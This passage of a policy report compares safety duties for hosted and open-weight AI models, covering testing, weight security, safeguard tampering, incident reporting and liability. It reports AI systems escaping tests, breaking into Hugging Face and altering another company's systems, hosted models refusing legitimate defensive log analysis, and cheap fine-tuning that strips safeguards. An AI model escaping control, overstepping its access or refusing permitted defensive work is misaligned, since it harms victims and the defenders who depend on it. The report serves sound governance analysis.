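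Those comparisons rely on general tests, and small models may do worse on long tasks such as breaking into a network. Ansari points out that performance also rises with the computing power used for each answer, so a person with one gaming card gets less out of the same weights than someone with a cluster. Hosts therefore keep some lasting importance, especially for large-scale attacks.

Legal duties that the US places on cloud hosts would not bind a host in Shanghai or a company that answers only to another government. The US government could extend customer checks to many data centres abroad by making them a condition of chip licences, as it did with the H200. It would have less influence over hosts that use Chinese chips. Smaller countries that build their own capacity to run models could adopt similar checks, but they would decide for themselves which customers were dangerous.

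Anyone with their own server can run an open model without a cloud host. A server with eight of the newest chips costs several hundred thousand dollars, which a large company, a rich criminal group or almost any government can afford. Duties on hosts would mainly stop people who can't afford a server or don't want to attract attention by buying one.

Falling costs also weaken any fixed threshold. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every eight months, the rate that Woodward and Rogoyski cite for training, then two years bring three halvings:

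760 chips × 2³ = 6,080 chips

By November 2028, a data centre just under the BIS threshold could run training that now requires about 6,000 H100s. BIS could lower the threshold, but each reduction would bring more ordinary businesses under the rule.

### Customers' privacy

Many companies choose open models to keep medical records, legal papers or trade secrets away from the model's developer. Requiring hosts to read and store every request would take away part of that benefit. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests intrudes on users far more than monitoring training runs does, and that the law on request monitoring is less developed than the technology.

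Filters can also obstruct people defending computers, as Hugging Face found in July. Truth on the Market argues that local open models may be the only affordable way to detect phishing and review security logs on billions of devices. Partly for that reason, the US defence research agency DARPA released the systems from its AI Cyber Challenge as open source.

A narrower rule would do less damage. Compute providers could use billing records to check only customers who rent many chips, without reading anyone's data. Hosts could check identities only for models that tests had found dangerous, delete logs after a fixed period, and let staff read only the exchanges that a filter had flagged. These limits would miss someone who rents a single server for a week, which is enough to run K3 slowly. A rule strict enough to catch that person would push large companies with secrets to protect onto their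 own servers, while hospitals and small firms that could not afford their own would have to accept the monitoring.

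## Which safety duties can be carried at which layer

Checks by hosts apply only while a model runs on a host's machines. The developer of a frontier model also has duties before launch, such as testing the model and guarding its weights, and further duties if something goes wrong afterwards. Some of these duties work as well for a downloadable model as for a hosted one. Others require the developer to control every copy, so nobody can perform them once the weights are public.

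### Testing before release

Any developer can test a model before release, whether it plans to sell access or publish the weights. Publishing the weights calls for a harder test, which examines how the model would behave if someone else modified it to be as dangerous as possible.

OpenAI ran such a test before releasing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since 2019, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined a skilled attacker who had at least a million dollars' worth of computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They made a version of gpt-oss that refused almost nothing, which they never released, and trained it to be as good as possible at biology and hacking.

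In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether the worsened model reached the company's "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss after testing a version trained to be more harmful. That version did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model below the High level, on all but one of the company's own biology tests. On four tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above a DeepSeek model. On most tests, some other open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. The researchers had not given the rival open models the same harmful training, so the study probably overstated how much gpt-oss added.

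The second question is an incremental-risk test, because it asks only what the new model adds. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can add up over many releases. If every developer may publish a model 5 per cent more dangerous than the best one already public, ten releases in a row allow:

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

The tenth model would be 63 per cent more dangerous than the starting point, although every release had passed. A fixed limit on dangerous abilities would prevent this.

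A test result also goes out of date as people find better ways to train and use a model. The developer of a hosted model can repeat the test and act on the result. OpenAI could repeat its test on gpt-oss, but a bad result would not affect the copies people already have. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, knew of no other frontier open model whose developer had reported this kind of test before release.

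The US government's voluntary review apparently leaves out open-weight models, so testing may be weakest where a mistake is hardest to undo. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, points to Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1, which reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, which the review would not cover.

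The timing of evaluations also matters more for open models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, reviewed a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI finished a month late and found a fault, the developer of a hosted model could still fix it, while the publisher of an open model could only issue a warning.

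### Securing the weights

A developer that keeps its weights private must protect them for as long as the model is dangerous, and so must any cloud company that stores a copy. For an open model, this duty ends when the developer publishes the weights. Until then it matters just as much, because a thief could take the weights before testing is finished.

A law can require a company to guard its weights, but the company may not be able to do so without help. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. Developers could make some improvements quickly, but securing buildings and hardware supply chains would probably take years. Private companies also lack the classified intelligence that governments have about who is trying to break in.

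Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the host's filters, so developers that never intend to publish their weights also have reason to test a version deliberately made less safe, though they usually face less pressure to do so.

### Safeguards inside the weights

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and this training goes wherever the weights go. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, measured how well it survives deliberate tampering. They subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering and made 40 attempts at each, with different settings. They scored the models from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly they answered harmful requests. They counted only tampered versions that had lost no more than a tenth of their score on a general knowledge and reasoning test, to make sure the models were still useful to an attacker.

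All 21 models, including five versions of Meta's Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened to keep their safeguards, scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering. The models had at most 8 billion weights, so the result may not apply exactly to a model as large as Kimi K3.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues) compared models with and without their safeguards, from half a billion to 405 billion weights, and found that the difference in dangerous abilities in biology, chemistry and hacking grew with size. Testing only the released version, with its safeguards in place, may therefore underestimate these abilities most in the largest models.

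A developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. For some models, they first removed documents that might teach skills related to biological weapons. They flagged documents with a list of keywords, and in one version of the filter a small AI model then checked some of the flagged documents to avoid discarding harmless science. The strictest filter removed about 8 per cent of the documents.

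Models trained on data with a subject filtered out did badly on questions about that subject but as well as the others on general tests. They still did badly on those questions after up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps, and often within a few dozen.

Ten thousand steps sounds like a lot, but it is cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run would take about ten hours on a modern AI chip and cost about 50 dollars. If the cost rose in proportion to the number of weights, the same run on a model of K3's size would cost:

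2.8 × 10¹² ÷ 6.9 × 10⁹ ≈ 406

406 × $50 ≈ $20,000

The true figure could be several times higher or lower, because nobody has published this experiment on a model that large.

Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested the effect of removing viral proteins from the training data of protein language models. These models learn patterns in protein sequences as a chatbot learns patterns in text. Going from the smallest model (8 million weights) to the largest (3 billion) raised a score for predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins by 0.196 with unfiltered data, but by only 0.071 with filtered data. On other proteins, the gains were almost the same.

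Filtering thus became more effective as models grew, and it did little harm to performance in other areas. But training on the missing data restored the lost performance. For the largest model, this took at most 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, or about 80 dollars of computing. An attacker also needs suitable data and some skill in machine learning, which may be larger obstacles for a lone amateur but would not stop a government or a well-organised criminal group.

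Filtering training data has other limits. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if it is given the relevant document or can search the web. Casper and colleagues doubt whether filtering can deal with hacking, because attackers and defenders rely on much the same knowledge. Filtering can also fail if a developer does too little of it. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology data in gpt-oss's training, but Wallace and colleagues found that this had no substantial effect.

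The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* objects that text was never the main obstacle to building a biological weapon, because the hard parts are hands-on skill, laboratory access, materials and getting past the companies that screen DNA orders. The gpt-oss test gives this some support, since even the worsened model did not match human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. But that model dates from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. The argument is a good reason to strengthen DNA screening, which works against users of either kind of model, but a weaker reason to stop testing models.

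### Filters, user checks and monitoring

Hosts can filter, check and log their own customers' use of either kind of model, but nobody does so for a private copy. A developer can publish a filter along with the weights, as Casper and colleagues recommend, but whoever runs the model can leave it out.

The developer of an open model also cannot see how people use it, and usually learns about its use only from download counts, researchers' work and news reports. Researchers can hide an identifying mark in a model's weights, or compare two sets of weights to see whether one descends from the other. These methods might show that a criminal's model began as a copy of K3, but not who had used it or what for.

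*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that the EU's code of practice acknowledges how hard it is to monitor open models after release. The code encourages their developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on the model. This limits expectations to what developers can do, but it means a mistake made before release may go unnoticed for a long time.

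### Hugging Face's investigation

Filters on hosted models can also stop people who are defending themselves. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) gives the company's own account of a break-in that month. An autonomous AI system entered through a malicious dataset, stole passwords and access keys, and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. It left a log of more than 17,000 events.

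Hosted models refused to do much of the analysis of this log because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days.

Coin Center calls safety rules that bind defenders but not attackers "friendly fire". Hugging Face drew a milder conclusion, advising other organisations to choose and test a capable model they can run themselves before an attack. It added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

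Hugging Face's business is distributing open models, so it has an interest in the lesson, but its account is specific and plausible. A less restricted hosted version for vetted defenders, such as Mythos 5, would help only those the host had approved before the emergency, and they would still have to send secrets to another company.

The incident is a weaker argument for publishing the most capable models. Hugging Face needed a model that could read thousands of log entries and would not refuse, which takes much less capability than planning and carrying out a break-in. A hospital without its own servers and engineers could not have done the same at short notice. The incident supports keeping good open models available to defenders, but not exempting those models from testing.

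### Reporting an incident

A company that runs a model can often see from its own records what went wrong, so a duty to report within 72 hours or 15 days is realistic. The developer of an open model may learn of an attack only from the news, or not at all, and a deadline is of little use until the developer knows.

When Hugging Face published its first account of the attack, it did not know which model was responsible, or whether that model was hosted or open. OpenAI later identified the attacking models as its own, which had escaped from a test. It could do so because it had been running them. If a criminal had used a private copy of an open model, Hugging Face might never have found out which one.

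For open models, a law could put more of the duty to report incidents on hosts, security firms and victims, who see the damage first. They could report to a government body, which would warn the developer and other users. The reports would still often not identify the model involved, so they would be a poor basis for deciding which releases had been mistakes.

### Liability

Someone harmed through a hosted model can sue a known company and seek its records in court. With a downloaded model, the harm may involve the original developer, someone who modified the weights, a repository, a host and the user, perhaps each in a different country. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear who should be held responsible when someone modifies an open model for harmful purposes.

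If the law made the original developer pay for all harm caused by later users, few companies would publish capable models. Exempting the developer entirely would leave a careless company with little financial reason to test. A court could instead judge the steps the developer took before publication, which it controls and can prove, such as whether it tested a version modified to be more harmful and acted on the result.

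The Institute for Security and Technology treats liability for severe harm, with no blanket exemption, as the fallback when an evaluator cannot block a release. It calls this the hardest part of the framework to define.

### A discovery ten days after launch

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. At that rate, ten days would produce:

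3,000,000 × 10 ÷ 30 = 1,000,000 downloads

Many of these are repeat or automated downloads, but an attacker needs only one copy.

Suppose a developer launches a new model, and ten days later a researcher discovers that it can write working attacks on the control software many water companies use. The developer's tests had missed this.

If the developer hosts the model, it can block such requests within a day, or switch the whole model off, as Anthropic did with two models in June. The developer can also search ten days of logs for accounts that used the ability, ban them, and preserve the evidence for the police. It can report to regulators and privately warn the makers of the control software. If other companies host the model under contract, they can do the same for their own customers.

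During the first week, the developer can test a new filter and ask outsiders to attack it. Regulators can check whether the filter works before the model returns. Water companies named in the logs can look for intruders. This work may take longer than a week, and customers who built products on the model will lose money in the meantime.

Within a year, the developer can retrain the model and replace it for everyone. Victims can sue, and prosecutors can use the logs. The developer still cannot take back attack code the model wrote in the first ten days, or abilities a competitor has already distilled from it.

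If the developer published the weights at launch, it can delete its own copy on the first day and ask repositories and hosts to do the same. The developer has no logs to search and no list of who holds the file. It can warn the makers of the control software, but a public warning would also show everyone with a copy what to try. Governments can order hosts in their own countries to stop offering the model, and the large hosts will probably comply.

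By the end of the week, the developer might publish a corrected version, which honest users would probably install but attackers would not. Large hosts could also add a filter. These steps would stop far more people if the model were as big as K3 than if it fit on a gaming computer.

Over the following year, protection depends mainly on how quickly the water companies install repairs. Other open models will probably have the same ability by then, so deleting the original model would make less and less difference. If the discovery had concerned a pandemic virus, there would be no software to repair.

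Openness has one advantage in this example. Many more people can examine a published model closely, so somebody might find the ability on the second day instead of the tenth. But early discovery helps most when someone can still withdraw the model.

### Staged release, safe harbours and licences

Several proposals are meant to keep the benefits of open models while reducing the risk of an irreversible mistake. The simplest is staged release, in which a developer first gives the model to a few testers, then offers it as a hosted service, and publishes the weights only if nothing serious turns up. Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3, though perhaps for commercial reasons. It ran the model on its own platform for 11 days before publishing the weights, so it could still have withheld them if it had found a serious problem in that time.

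Eleven days is short, and nobody has established how long would be enough. Customers of a hosted service also can't modify the model as freely as people who hold the weights, so their use may not reveal how dangerous a modified version could be. Casper and colleagues suggest steps between hosting a model and releasing its weights. A developer could let customers retrain a model on its own servers and monitor what they try. It could also keep part of the model on its servers while customers run the rest, but that slows every answer, and attackers might reconstruct the missing part. Encryption that would let a customer hold a model without being able to run it alone so far works only for models with tens of millions of weights, tens of thousands of times fewer than K3 has.

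A developer could also wait until another company has published an equally capable model. Its own release would then add little risk, but it would attract fewer users, so waiting is unappealing to companies that publish models to win a following.

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose a tiered system. The more dangerous a model looked in testing, the more limited its release would be, and developers would publish weights only with credible evidence that they could manage the risks. Developers and governments would first have to agree on the tests and limits. Özcan and colleagues concede that no common standard exists at present, so one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

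In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposed an antitrust safe harbour for the leading American laboratories, which want one so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. To qualify, the laboratories would have to promise to publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, after each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. Companies that now choose Chinese models could then plan around an American alternative.

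The exemption would give laboratories a reason to accept outside tests without legally requiring them to. But a laboratory that did not want the exemption would have no new duty, and a fixed schedule would pressure evaluators to pass each model in time. Congress would also have to keep companies from using cooperation on security to limit competition. If Congress also protected developers from lawsuits once a model had passed, they would have less reason to look for dangers the evaluators had missed.

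Developers can add limits on use to a licence with almost no effort, but few licences for open models contain them. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January. They found that 21.2 per cent came with an acceptable-use policy, while 61.4 per cent had permissive licences that leave little room for one.

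Chae and colleagues also doubt that such policies would hold up in court. Copyright may not protect weights, because no human wrote them, and American judges are reluctant to enforce terms that a user never clearly accepted. The developer has no practical way to discover a breach. Özcan and colleagues cite Meta, whose models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. Licence terms can still influence large companies with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but those companies are the least likely to build weapons.

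MacCarthy would require testing and ban models that fail. Repositories and cloud companies would have to remove a banned model, which would drive it into the underground markets where stolen credit cards are sold. He accepts that American law could not reach foreign sites and wants an agreement with China to close that gap. The ban would need clear rules about modified copies, because Hugging Face still carried thousands of models with their safeguards removed when Stokel-Walker looked into its policy in November (*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, 2026).

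The table compares the duties for a hosted model and for one whose weights are public.

| Duty | Hosted model | Downloadable model | What is lost once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Developer, outside evaluators | The same, on a deliberately worsened version | The chance to act on a later result |
| Securing weights | Developer and its cloud companies | Developer, until publication | The whole duty |
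| Built-in safeguards | Developer, which can update them | Developer, before publication only | Durability, since a skilled user can remove them cheaply |
| Filters and user checks | Host | Each host, for its own customers | Any check on private copies |
| Monitoring | Host | Each host, for its own customers | Any record of private use |
| Incident reporting | Developer or host, from its own logs | Hosts, victims and investigators | Often, knowledge of which model was involved |
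| Correction and withdrawal | Developer, for everyone at once | Each holder, for its own copy | The power to recall the model or force an update |
| Liability | A known company with records | Whoever a court can find | Often the evidence, and sometimes the defendant |
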